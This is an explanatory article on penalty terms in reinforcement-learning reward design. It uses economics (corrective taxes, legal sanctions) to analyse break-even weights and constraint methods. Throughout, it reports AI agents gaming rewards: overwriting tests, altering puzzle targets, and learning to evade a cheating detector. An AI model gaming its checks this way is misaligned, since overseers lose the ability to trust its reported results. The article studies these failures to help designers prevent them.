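# Penalty terms for known exploits in reward design, and how penalised measures get gamed

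## What is a penalty term, and how can it fail?

A penalty term is an amount that a designer subtracts from a score to discourage some behaviour. Penalty terms are common in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. Designers usually add a penalty after noticing a way for the score to rise while the work gets worse.

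The number is the *reward*. The system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions, and training changes that rule. An *optimiser* is any process or agent that searches for whatever scores highest. In machine learning this is the training algorithm, but a firm cutting its costs is also an optimiser. The search can do damage even if it never finds the highest-scoring policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) counts any search that tends to move towards higher-scoring policies as optimising, whether or not it reaches the best one.

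Designers can seldom measure what they want, the *true objective*, so they train on a stand-in, the *proxy reward*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test environments a reward function, which the agent receives, and a hidden performance function, which captures what the designers want. The two differ on purpose in several of the environments. An *exploit* is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without serving the true objective, and using one is *reward hacking*.

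### The boat race and the urge to patch

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a much-cited exploit in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress round the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the game, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent instead circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

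*AI Safety Gridworlds* includes a simplified boat race, which *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reuses on a five-by-five grid. An agent earns 3 points each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction, so it can collect points repeatedly by stepping on and off a single tile while its true return stays at zero. An agent trained only on the proxy reward discovers this exploit without any hint.

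Someone watching the boat circle will probably think first of keeping the game's score and subtracting points for circling. This patch is easy to add, leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, and requires no knowledge beyond what the designer has just seen. OpenAI listed more laborious remedies, such as imitating human players or having people rate the agent's runs. The difficulty with the patch is that the designer has to define circling. If the penalty applies to full turns in one direction, a boat that shuttles back and forth between the targets avoids it.

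### The formula

In symbols, the patched score is

R′ = R − λM

Here R is the proxy reward before any penalty, and M is the *penalised measure*, the observed quantity that the penalty is based on. The *penalty weight* λ (lambda) sets how much reward each unit of M removes, and R′ is the score that training uses. The formula does not include the *harm*, H, which is what the designer wants to reduce. M is a proxy for H, just as R is a proxy for the true objective, so the patched reward contains two proxies where the original had one.

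The running example here is a coding agent, a language model that writes and tests software. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the agent gets a real code repository as it stood at some past date, along with a description of a problem, and is rewarded for passing tests that fail before the correct fix and pass after it. The agent can earn this reward by solving the problem, but also by overwriting the tests so that they always pass.

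In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) reduced this to two files. One holds an arithmetic puzzle (combine these numbers, using each once, to reach that target) and the other holds the test. The model may edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward, which training never uses, is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. When the researchers trained eight models directly on the proxy, two learned to cheat and the other six got better at arithmetic, so models don't always learn to use an available exploit. Some of those six did learn to cheat when they were first trained on examples that included cheating. One of them, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first imitated about 15,600 worked examples, of which roughly 1.2 per cent happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning, it cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles.

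A penalty changes how such a model's attempts compare with one another. In the training method that most of these experiments use, the algorithm samples several attempts at the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. Suppose there are four attempts, of which one is an honest solution, one overwrites the test and two are honest failures. Without a penalty, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0 and the average is 0.5, so training reinforces the cheat as strongly as the solution. With λ = 2 and M = 1 for the attempt that overwrites the test, the rewards become 1, −1, 0 and 0 and the average is 0, so training reinforces only the honest solution and suppresses the cheat.

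### Forms of penalty

M usually comes from a *detector*: a rule, a classifier or a judging model. The simplest penalty is a fixed deduction whenever the detector fires. Khalifa and colleagues gave a caught cheat a reward of 1 − p instead of 1, with p at 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Every cheat in their environment involves editing a file, so an automatic comparison of the files is enough to catch it. All three penalties brought cheating below 20 per cent, the larger ones more effectively, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Fixed penalties can also be added together, as in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), which subtracted 0.5 for each undesirable habit that a judging model found in a reply. A floor under the total reward weakens the penalty. A worked example in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training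 of Language Models* (2026) deducts 0.3 for reasoning in loops and 0.5 for omitting the required answer format, but never lets the reward drop below zero. An answer worth 0.4 with both faults therefore loses only 0.4 instead of 0.8.

A proportional penalty increases with the detector's suspicion score. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent on R − λψ, where ψ is a score between 0 and 1. A designer can also penalise only the part of the score above a threshold c, which makes the penalty λ × max(0, M − c). The table shows all three penalties for a solution that passes its tests (R = 1), with λ = 2 and a cut-off of 0.5.

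| Detector score | R′ with a flat charge | R′ with a proportional charge | R′ with a charge above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | −1.0 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.95 | −1.0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The same λ has different effects in the three columns. With the threshold, even a near-certain cheat keeps a positive reward. The proportional penalty subtracts 0.6 from the reward for a solution that may well be honest. It also rewards the optimiser for every small reduction in the score, however it is achieved, whereas the flat penalty rewards it only for bringing the score below the cutoff.

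The weight λ can also change. One method in *IR³* (2026) sets a limit on the average amount of hacking, raises λ while the policy is over the limit, and lowers it afterwards.

### Charging for an exploit and removing it

All of these penalties leave the exploit available and subtract reward for using it. The alternative is to repair the environment so that the exploit earns no reward. For the overwritten test, this means ignoring the agent's copy of the test file and running its solution against the original. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) scores models this way to find out how much of their reward is real. Repairing the environment removes the need to choose λ or to build a detector that the agent could fool.

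Developers do both. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that agents had been retrieving finished fixes from the repository's history and from leftover copies of the code. Its developers deleted those sources and isolated and restored the protected test files. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes grading each submission in a separate environment and then having a judging model inspect whatever passed. Submissions judged to be successful hacks got zero reward, which amounts to a flat penalty equal to the reward the hack had earned.

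Repairing a reward can also fail. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined coding tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions, and used a language model to judge whether newly written tests fixed the problem. The judge reported seven such tasks as repaired, but running the tests showed that only one was. Seven tasks is a small sample, but the judge was also wrong on 30 of the 61 individual verdicts that the researchers could check by running code. Some rewards also can't be repaired by locking a file. When the score is a model's estimate of how good a short story is, a designer who spots a bad habit can retrain the estimator or penalise the habit, and adding a penalty is quicker.

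### Goodhart's law and three failures

What happens next is usually called Goodhart's law, which in its popular version holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces his own wording, that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In other words, a number that tracks something useful can stop tracking it once someone tries to raise or lower the number.

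Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms. In the most basic, selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score, even if nothing is trying to exploit them. With a penalty, a detector will by chance underrate a few of thousands of cheating attempts. Those few get the best rewards, so training produces more like them. The law therefore applies to M as well as to R, and Skalse and colleagues prove that almost no proxies are immune to this kind of divergence unless one restricts the set of policies.

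"The penalty got Goodharted" is too vague a diagnosis to act on, because a penalty can fail in three ways that call for different responses. Its weight can be wrong, it can miss similar exploits, or the optimiser can game the measure by lowering M without removing H.

The easiest failure to see is a wrong weight. Jiang and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, with the same type of detector at several weights. In one series, cheats made up 82 per cent of passing solutions with no penalty, 81 per cent at λ = 0.5, 30 per cent at λ = 1 and 3 per cent at λ = 10. The starting rate is artificially high because the prompt told the model to pass the tests by any means necessary. The detector worked, but at the low weights a detected cheat could still score higher than an honest failure. The break-even weight, at which cheating stops being advantageous, depends on the task. That may be why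 penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 were enough in *Countdown-Code*, where the model could solve many of the puzzles honestly. A weight can also be too large. At λ = 10, a mild false suspicion of 0.2 subtracts twice the reward an honest solution received for passing. Honest passes still rose from 8 to 27 per cent of attempts in these runs, but with a less accurate detector, false suspicions could do serious harm.

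A penalty's weight hardly matters if the penalty misses similar exploits, because the optimiser can switch to one of those instead. This is called *substitution*. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that learned to cheat in *Countdown-Code* without any examples, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach and never touched the test file. A detector that watched only the test file would have found no cheating, although the model cheated on 60 per cent of puzzles. Baldo and colleagues saw the same problem in a model they trained to write counselling replies. The share of replies opening with "Okay" kept rising despite the existing penalties, until they added one that explicitly covered that opening. The list of penalties tended to grow during training because the most common habits became rarer but did not disappear.

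Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether heavier penalties keep a model from finding loopholes. They rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulated environments, left out the amendments that had closed known loopholes, and trained a model to score well under the rules. Then they multiplied the negative terms in the scoring by up to 20. The model took longer to find its first loophole, but the share of historical loopholes it eventually found stayed largely the same. That makes sense if using a loophole counts as complying with the rules, since a larger penalty for violations wouldn't apply. A language model simulated the consequences throughout, so the result is evidence about the mechanism but not much evidence about how often real rules would fail.

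A gamed measure is harder to notice. Jiang and colleagues also tried a detector that used only the text of the submitted code, at λ = 10, a weight that had nearly eliminated cheating when the detector used the model's internal states. When given one cheating and one honest solution, the text detector at first rated the cheat as more suspicious 96 per cent of the time. By step 240 of training, it did so only 14 per cent of the time, well below the 50 per cent expected by chance. It scored 339 of 344 cheating solutions below 0.5, and cheats again made up 46 per cent of the passing solutions in training. Raising λ further would only have increased the reward for evading the detector. The penalised scores alone would have looked like success. The researchers could tell otherwise because they had labelled the solutions independently, and because a second detector that played no part in the reward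 still flagged 96 per cent of the cheats.

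## How large does a penalty have to be?

The penalty weight at which cheating stops scoring higher than honest work depends on how often honest work succeeds and how much more often the detector flags cheating attempts than honest ones.

### The break-even weight

Take the coding agent again, with a flat penalty of λ each time the detector fires. Overwriting the tests always earns a reward of 1, and the detector catches it with probability p, the *detection rate*. Honest work earns s on average, because the agent solves only some of the problems, and the detector wrongly flags it with probability f, the *false-positive rate*. The expected rewards are:

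Cheating: 1 − λp

Honest work: s − λf

As long as p is larger than f, honest work pays better when

λ > (1 − s) / (p − f)

The top of the fraction is the reward advantage of cheating before any penalty. The bottom is how much cheating raises the chance of a penalty. Legal fines involve the same trade-off between the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught. For a proportional penalty, p and f become the average suspicion scores of cheats and of honest attempts.

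Suppose the agent solves 35 per cent of problems honestly, so s = 0.35. If the detector catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest attempts, the weight λ must exceed 0.65/0.8, or about 0.81. If those rates are 70 and 30 per cent, λ must exceed about 1.63. If the two rates are equal, the penalty lowers the expected reward for honest work and cheating by the same amount, so no weight is enough. If the detector flags honest work more often than cheating, raising λ makes cheating more attractive.

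An average value of s can be misleading, because the agent finds some problems much harder than others. With the better detector, a weight of 1 looks safe at s = 0.35, but cheating still has the higher expected reward on any problem that the agent solves less than 20 per cent of the time. On a problem it can never solve, the weight must exceed 1/(p − f), which is 1.25.

The formula also treats p as fixed, but training changes the policy and can change p with it. With λ = 1 and the better detector, a cheat initially earns 0.1 on average and an honest attempt earns 0.25. If the policy then drifts towards cheats that the detector misses, and p falls from 0.9 to 0.4 while f stays at 0.1, the required weight rises to about 2.17. At the old weight of 1, a cheat now earns 0.6 on average and an honest attempt still earns 0.25, so cheating again earns more than honest work even though the reward function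 hasn't changed.

A designer could leave a margin by setting a larger weight. A weight of 2.5 would have kept cheating unprofitable until the detection rate, p, fell to 0.36. But each drop of 0.1 in p would then have added 0.25 to a cheat's average reward, compared with 0.1 at the old weight.

### When the penalty is too heavy

Setting λ at 10 provides a margin, but with f at 0.1 it deducts an average of 1 from an honest attempt, nearly three times the 0.35 that the attempt earns. Training will then mostly teach the policy to avoid flags. If the detector tends to flag unusual code, the policy will learn to avoid unusual code, whether or not it is correct.

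A large penalty can also make doing nothing the best option. If an empty submission earns 0 and never triggers the detector, it beats honest work once λ exceeds s/f. The table shows this upper limit on λ next to the break-even weight, again with s = 0.35.

| Detection rate p | False-positive rate f | λ must exceed this to deter cheating | λ must stay below this to keep honest work worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
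| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 3.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | no weight works | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.17 | 3.50 |

With rates of 0.7 and 0.3, no weight works, because any weight large enough to deter cheating also makes an empty submission better than an honest attempt. A usable weight exists only when f is smaller than s × p, so hard problems need much more accurate detectors. On a problem that the agent solves one time in twenty, even the detector with rates of 0.9 and 0.1 leaves no usable weight. The designer could also penalise empty submissions, but would then have to choose a weight for that penalty too.

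In most real tasks the designer doesn't know p, f or s in advance. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei pointed out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a designer cannot work out before training which penalty weight will give a particular level of safety. Too small a penalty produces unsafe behaviour, and too severe a penalty may keep the agent from learning anything. They cited earlier experiments that had run into both problems.

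### What a collision costs in published driving rewards

A penalty's weight determines how much other reward it takes to outweigh it, and designers don't always check this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed the rewards that researchers had used to train simulated cars. They had enough detail on nine reward functions to score two imagined drives, one in which the car drives normally but crashes halfway to its destination, and one in which it never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the drive that ended in a crash the higher score.

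Knox and colleagues then worked out how many kilometres a car would have to drive per collision for driving and staying parked to score the same. For example, a car might earn 1 for a 10-kilometre trip, in proportion to the distance covered, and lose 5 for a collision that ends the trip. A crash halfway scores 0.5 − 5 = −4.5, so it takes 4.5 completed trips to make up for it. Those trips cover 45 kilometres and the failed one covers 5, so driving scores higher than parking as long as the car crashes less than once every 50 kilometres.

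Even the strictest of the nine published rewards would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The estimate of the drunk driver's crash rate is rough, since it takes police-reported collisions for that age group and multiplies the risk by 37 to allow for alcohol. But no plausible error in that estimate would account for a 2,000-fold difference. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, to which road-safety standards don't apply.

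Lenient penalties are defensible early in training. A car that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, so under a realistic collision penalty its best policy is to stay parked, where it learns nothing about driving. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They object to leaving the beginner's weight in the final reward. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably, which probably favours weights that suit a learner.

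### Normalising rewards within a group

The break-even formula compares average rewards, but many training algorithms rescale rewards before using them. The group-based method described earlier is called *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). After subtracting the group's average reward μ, its standard version also divides by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

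Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

The result, Aᵢ, is the attempt's *advantage*, which is positive for the above-average attempts that training reinforces.

The division changes the effect of λ. The table uses the same group of four attempts as before: an honest solution, a cheat that the detector catches, and two honest failures.

| λ | Advantage of the solution | Advantage of the caught cheat | Advantage of each failure |
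|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.74 | −1.72 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.59 | −1.73 | 0.57 |

Beyond a certain point, a heavier penalty hardly changes how strongly training discourages the cheat, but it shrinks the gap between solving the problem and failing, because the one large negative reward inflates σ. At λ = 100, training reinforces honest failures almost as strongly as the solution. Without the division by σ, the solution would stay exactly 1 ahead of the failures at every penalty weight.

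*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, the normalised advantage keeps only the sign of the difference between the two rewards. The size of the penalty therefore matters only when it changes which reward is higher. When a caught cheat is paired with an honest failure, a penalty weight of 1.1 has the same effect as a weight of 10, but a weight of 0.9 reinforces the cheat.

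The penalty also works poorly when every attempt in a group is a cheat. If the detector catches all of them, their rewards are equal and the penalty has no effect on the policy. If it catches three out of four, the one it missed gets an advantage of 1.73, whatever the value of λ. A policy that already cheats on almost every attempt is therefore trained strongly towards undetected cheats and only weakly towards honesty.

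Detector quality matters as much here as in the break-even formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO with a grader that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/σ, where J is the grader's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Statisticians call J Youden's index, and for a cheating detector it equals p − f. When J = 0, the policy learns nothing. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, gives the same scaling factor.

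According to this theory, wrong answers should die out whenever J is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested this prediction by training models from three families on real but weak test suites. Wrong solutions that passed the tests declined slightly in one family and held steady in the other two. Nearly half of the reward for wrongly accepted solutions went to code with real bugs. A positive p − f is even less reassuring for a penalty, because λ must also overcome the head start of 1 − s.

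### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer who doesn't know the right weight can choose an acceptable amount of M and let the algorithm find the weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains the idea with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. With a fixed fine, reckless driving may still be profitable if trips pay well enough. The designer can instead choose an acceptable collision rate and have the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

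Formally, the task is to maximise the average reward J_R(π) of a policy π while keeping the average penalised measure J_M(π) at or below a limit d. The usual method combines the two in an expression called the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_M(π) − d)

Training adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ, now called a *Lagrange multiplier*, to decrease it. After each round, the multiplier changes as follows:

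λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_M − d))

Here α sets the size of the adjustment, and λ rises while M is over the limit and falls while M is under it, but never goes below zero.

Suppose the detector flags 90 per cent of cheats and 10 per cent of honest attempts, and the designer allows it to flag at most 20 per cent of all attempts. If half of the attempts are cheats, it flags 50 per cent, which is 30 percentage points (0.3) over the limit. With α = 0.5, each update adds 0.15 to the weight. After six updates, λ has risen from 0 to 0.9. This is above the break-even weight of 0.81, which nobody needed to know in advance, so honest work now gets more reward than cheating.

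However, the weight keeps rising past that point until the flagged share has dropped to 20 per cent, by which time it may be far too high. It then falls, possibly so far that the agent again gains more reward by cheating. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe these overshoots and oscillations as a known weakness that leads agents to break the limit during training. They borrow a remedy from industrial control systems, making the weight respond to the current excess and how fast it is changing, as well as to the excess accumulated so far. The designer still has numbers to tune. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later collection of test environments, a high starting weight can interfere with the task and a low one delays safe behaviour.

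The limit also has to be one that honest work can meet. An entirely honest policy triggers this detector on 10 per cent of attempts, so it cannot meet a limit of 5 per cent. The weight λ would keep rising past 3.5, where empty submissions become the better option. A limit of zero is worse still, because M can never fall below it, so λ can never decrease.

Early results show how much a limit can reduce return. Ray and colleagues built 18 environments in which simulated robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. They allowed an average of 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting this limit. One of them, PPO-Lagrangian, kept only 24 per cent of the return that the same algorithm earned without a limit, and on the four-legged robot Doggo it kept none. Some of the lost return had come from unsafe shortcuts, which the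 limit was meant to prevent. The loss on Doggo is harder to justify, because the unconstrained algorithm had learned to walk and the constrained one struggled to. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) reduced the limit from 25 to 0, training became unstable and the Lagrangian methods could not reach a reasonable reward.

Group normalisation interferes with adaptive weights too. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that if the algorithm combines the reward and the penalty before normalising, the effective weight becomes λ times the standard deviation of M, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. The effective weight therefore varies from group to group and no longer matches the one the algorithm set.

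The distortion can make the penalty too strong or too weak. In a small grid world with lava, it pushed violations to almost zero even though the weights were small and the limit allowed 1 per cent. In a driving simulation, the car stayed within the drivable area in only 88.7 per cent of the ordinary test scenes, against a target of 99 per cent, even though the weight on that constraint rose almost to its maximum. Normalising the reward and the penalty separately before combining them, as Girgis and colleagues propose, raised compliance to 92.8 per cent.

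Separate normalisation also changes the meaning of λ, because the penalty for a flag depends on how rare flags are in the group. In a group of eight attempts, a lone flag has a normalised value of 2.65, but if half the attempts are flagged, each flag has a value of 1. A single false positive among seven clean attempts is therefore penalised more than twice as heavily as a correct flag in a group where half are flagged.

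### Why a limit does not repair the measure

An adaptive weight responds only to M. In the example with a limit of 20 per cent, a policy that cheats on one attempt in eight is exactly at the limit when p is 0.9. If p falls to 0.4, the detector flags about 14 per cent of that policy's attempts. Because this is below the limit, the algorithm lowers λ, even though the weight needed to deter cheating has risen from 0.81 to 2.17. Cheating can increase to one attempt in three before the policy reaches the limit again. If p falls to 0.2, the policy can cheat on every attempt and stay within the limit.

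Better optimisation would not help. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) sets out the standard theory, in which, under certain mathematical conditions, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian version have the same best value. The multiplier at that solution is the weight a perfectly informed designer would have chosen for the penalty on M, but finding it adds no information about H.

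Ray and colleagues addressed a broader version of this objection, that constraints only move the problem of specifying what one wants from the reward to the limit. They replied that a machine can learn constraints from human judgements just as it learns rewards, and that a rule such as not hitting people transfers between tasks better than a task reward does. Both points are reasons to keep prohibitions separate from the task, but if the penalised measure is poor, an optimiser can still learn to lower it.

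The constrained method in *IR³* is a recent example with language models. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) first infer from a trained model's replies what reward it appears to have learned, then split that reward into many small features. They mark a feature as suspect if it contributes unusually strongly to the reward in a set of known hacks. The penalised measure is the combined contribution of the suspect features. One of their methods subtracts it with a fixed weight. The constrained method caps it, typically at 10 to 20 per cent of its original level, and adjusts the weight during training.

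The cap performed about as well as a well-chosen fixed weight, and it saved the researchers from tuning the weight by hand. In a test with a ground-truth reward, the gap between that reward and the proxy fell from 1.86 to 0.41 with the fixed weight and to 0.45 with the cap. In another test, the share of harmless requests that the model refused fell from 23.4 per cent to 8.2 per cent with the fixed weight and to 8.8 per cent with the cap.

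The researchers measured these improvements separately from the penalised score, which is good evidence that the score tracked real hacking in their experiments. Their guarantee that the cap keeps hacking low once training has settled covers only the reconstructed score. That score depends on roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of known hacks, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against hacks nobody has anticipated. A new exploit that relies on other features would leave the score below the cap, so the weight would not rise in response.

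## How far does the comparison with corrective taxes hold?

The corrective tax is an older version of the penalty term, from economics. Economists call a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders a *negative externality*. In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Cecil Pigou recommended taxing producers who cause one. Such a *corrective tax*, or Pigouvian tax, ideally equals the activity's *marginal damage*, which is the harm done by one more unit of it.

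### A factory and its neighbours

Suppose a factory can make up to ten units of a product a day. The first unit earns a profit of $95, the second $85, and so on down to $5 for the tenth. Making each unit releases a kilogram of smoke, which does $40 of damage to the neighbours. Without a tax, the factory makes all ten units, although the last four earn only $80 in total and cause $160 of damage.

With a tax of $40 per kilogram, a unit is worth making only if it earns more than $40, so the factory stops after six units.

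| | No tax | Tax of $40 per kilogram | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Profit before tax | $500 | $420 | $0 |
| Damage to neighbours | $400 | $240 | $0 |
| Profit minus damage | $100 | $180 | $0 |
| Tax paid | $0 | $240 | $0 |

The tax itself doesn't affect the fourth row, because it only moves money from the factory to the government. To set the tax, the regulator had to know the damage per kilogram but not the factory's profits. The factory compared its own profits with the tax and gave up the units whose profit was less than the damage they caused.

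Each part has a counterpart in reward design.

| Pollution tax | Reward design |
|---|---|
| Profit before tax | Proxy reward, R |
| Damage to neighbours | Harm, H |
| Emissions recorded at the chimney | Penalised measure, M |
| Tax rate | Penalty weight, λ |
| Firm | The policy, which acts, and the training algorithm, which searches |
| Regulator | Designer |

If R correctly measures the benefit of the agent's work, and every unit of M does the same amount of harm, then setting λ to that amount, in the same units as the reward, makes R − λM the true objective. Money provides a common unit for profit and damage, but a designer who rewards passed tests has to decide how many passed tests would offset the harm of a deleted database.

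### Who has drawn the comparison

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came close to this comparison when it discussed robots that do incidental damage. It described avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, since there is no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. It suggested penalising changes to the environment or giving the agent a limited "budget" of impact, which limits the amount of harm without setting a price on it, but it did not propose a tax.

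Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, took the economics literally. They trained several agents together, each with its own reward, in settings where agents that pursue only their own rewards leave the group worse off. An additional agent, the *tax planner*, observes the situation and everyone's actions, then sets a tax rate θ and an allowance rate δ for each agent. Agent i's reward becomes

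rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ × (total tax collected)

For example, if two agents earn 10 and 2, and the planner taxes the first at 50 per cent and the second at zero, it collects 5. If it then pays 1 back to the first agent and 4 to the second, both end up with 6. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' original rewards, so it learns to set taxes and allowances that raise that total. An extra term in its training keeps the taxes and allowances roughly in balance.

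Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the total reward when everyone acts optimally, minus the total when this agent deviates. As printed, their formula adds that shortfall to the agent's reward, so the agent would gain by doing damage. A tax has to subtract it, and should count only what the other agents lose. In a game where two cooperating players get 3 each, suppose a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. The other player loses 3, and a tax of 3 leaves the defector with 2, less than the 3 from cooperating. But the total falls only from 6 to 5, and a tax based on that fall would be 1, which leaves the defector with 4, more than the 3 from cooperating.

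The learned planner avoids this problem because it is trained on the total reward and never has to calculate the externality. Hua and colleagues report that it achieved a higher total reward than earlier methods in two standard test environments, Escape Room and Cleanup. Their proof that it approximates the ideal tax ignores the agents' influence on one another. The method also needs an exact record of the harm, which the designer of a coding agent lacks. The harm in these games is a loss of reward to other agents, which the simulation records, so the planner doesn't need a penalised measure to stand in for it.

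Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, made the comparison in the other direction, from machine learning to public policy. He describes what he calls the strong version of Goodhart's law, in which optimising a proxy too effectively makes the real goal worse than if nobody had tried. He takes one remedy, *regularisation*, from machine learning, where it means a penalty that keeps a model simple or close to typical. His equivalents in other fields include a progressive tax code, court fees that rise with the square of the number of lawsuits an organisation files, and a tax on stored user data. He doesn't mention Pigou, and he lists negative externalities only as a related concept.

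Pigou's corrective tax is supposed to be proportional to the harm, but Sohl-Dickstein writes that regularisation doesn't have to target the undesirable behaviour, and that penalising almost any departure from the typical works well. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found a limit to this claim for a common penalty on *KL divergence*, a measure of how far a trained model's outputs have drifted from the original model's. In theory, the penalty can work well when the errors in the reward are *light-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are vanishingly rare, but it doesn't solve the problem when the errors are heavy-tailed.

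*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) compares reward design with incomplete contracting, in which the parties can't specify what should happen in every situation. For substitution, where the agent switches to an exploit that the penalty doesn't cover, this is a better comparison than corrective taxes.

### Prices and sanctions

An economist would call the tax a success even though the factory still does $240 of damage a day. Whether a reward designer should accept a similar result depends on the purpose of the penalty.

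*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984), an article on the economics of law, distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. Living Economics' short summary of the idea, *Prices and Sanctions?*, illustrates the difference with parking fines and drunk-driving penalties. Courts seldom charge more for a repeated parking offence, so a driver can treat the fine as the cost of a convenient space. Courts readily increase the penalty for repeated drunk driving because they want it to stop.

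The penalty for a side effect should usually work like a corrective tax and equal the harm done. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase that is in its way. If the vase is worth 5 and the only other route wastes time worth 20, the robot should break the vase. A penalty of 5 leads it to do so, but a penalty of 1,000 makes it take the detour. According to Living Economics, pricing a harmful act is efficient when officials can best judge the harm and the people acting can best judge the benefit. The robot's case fits, since the designer knows roughly what vases are worth and the robot discovers how long the detours are.

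An exploit calls for a sanction rather than a corrective tax, because the designer gains nothing when an agent overwrites its tests, and so no amount of overwriting is worth the harm. Corrective taxes are based on the assumption that the factory's profit is a real gain, but the reward for a cheat is only an error in the score. Suppose a designer estimates that cleaning up after each cheat is equivalent to losing 0.3 of reward, and sets λ at 0.3. Even with a perfect detector, cheating then earns 0.7 after the penalty, twice as much as the honest work in the earlier example.

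Cooter (1999), in *Punitive Damages, Social Norms, and Economic Analysis*, explains that a payment should equal the victim's loss when the law permits an act at a price, but has to exceed the wrongdoer's gain when the law forbids the act. The break-even weight from the previous section, (1 − s)/(p − f), is a sanction because its numerator is the agent's gain from cheating and the formula doesn't include the harm.

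Cooter calls a payment that exactly cancels the gain *perfect disgorgement*. Beam's developers gave detected hacks zero reward, which has this effect on problems the agent can't solve honestly. A detected hack and an honest failure both earn zero on those problems, so even a perfect detector doesn't make hacking less rewarding than failing honestly. To deter hacking, the penalty must be slightly larger than the gain.

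A designer may still have to tolerate some cheating, even though it has no value. The last few cheats may be so hard to tell from unusual but correct code that deterring them would do more harm than good.

Sanctions also have an advantage in law that they lose in training. Living Economics argues that most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable penalty, so choosing the right rule may matter more than choosing the exact penalty. Only some people treat a sanction as a price and discount it by the chance of getting caught. A training algorithm always does this, because prices and sanctions both enter the reward as a number to subtract. Making the number very large doesn't forbid the action, and as the previous section showed, group normalisation can cancel most of the increase.

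Some harms call for prohibition even though the activity that causes them is useful. Cooter's example is the death of a child, for which no payment could compensate the parents. He suggests calculating liability from the care that society expects. If people should spend $100 on a precaution that reduces the chance of a child's death by 1 in 10,000, liability for a death should be $100 divided by 0.0001, or $1 million.

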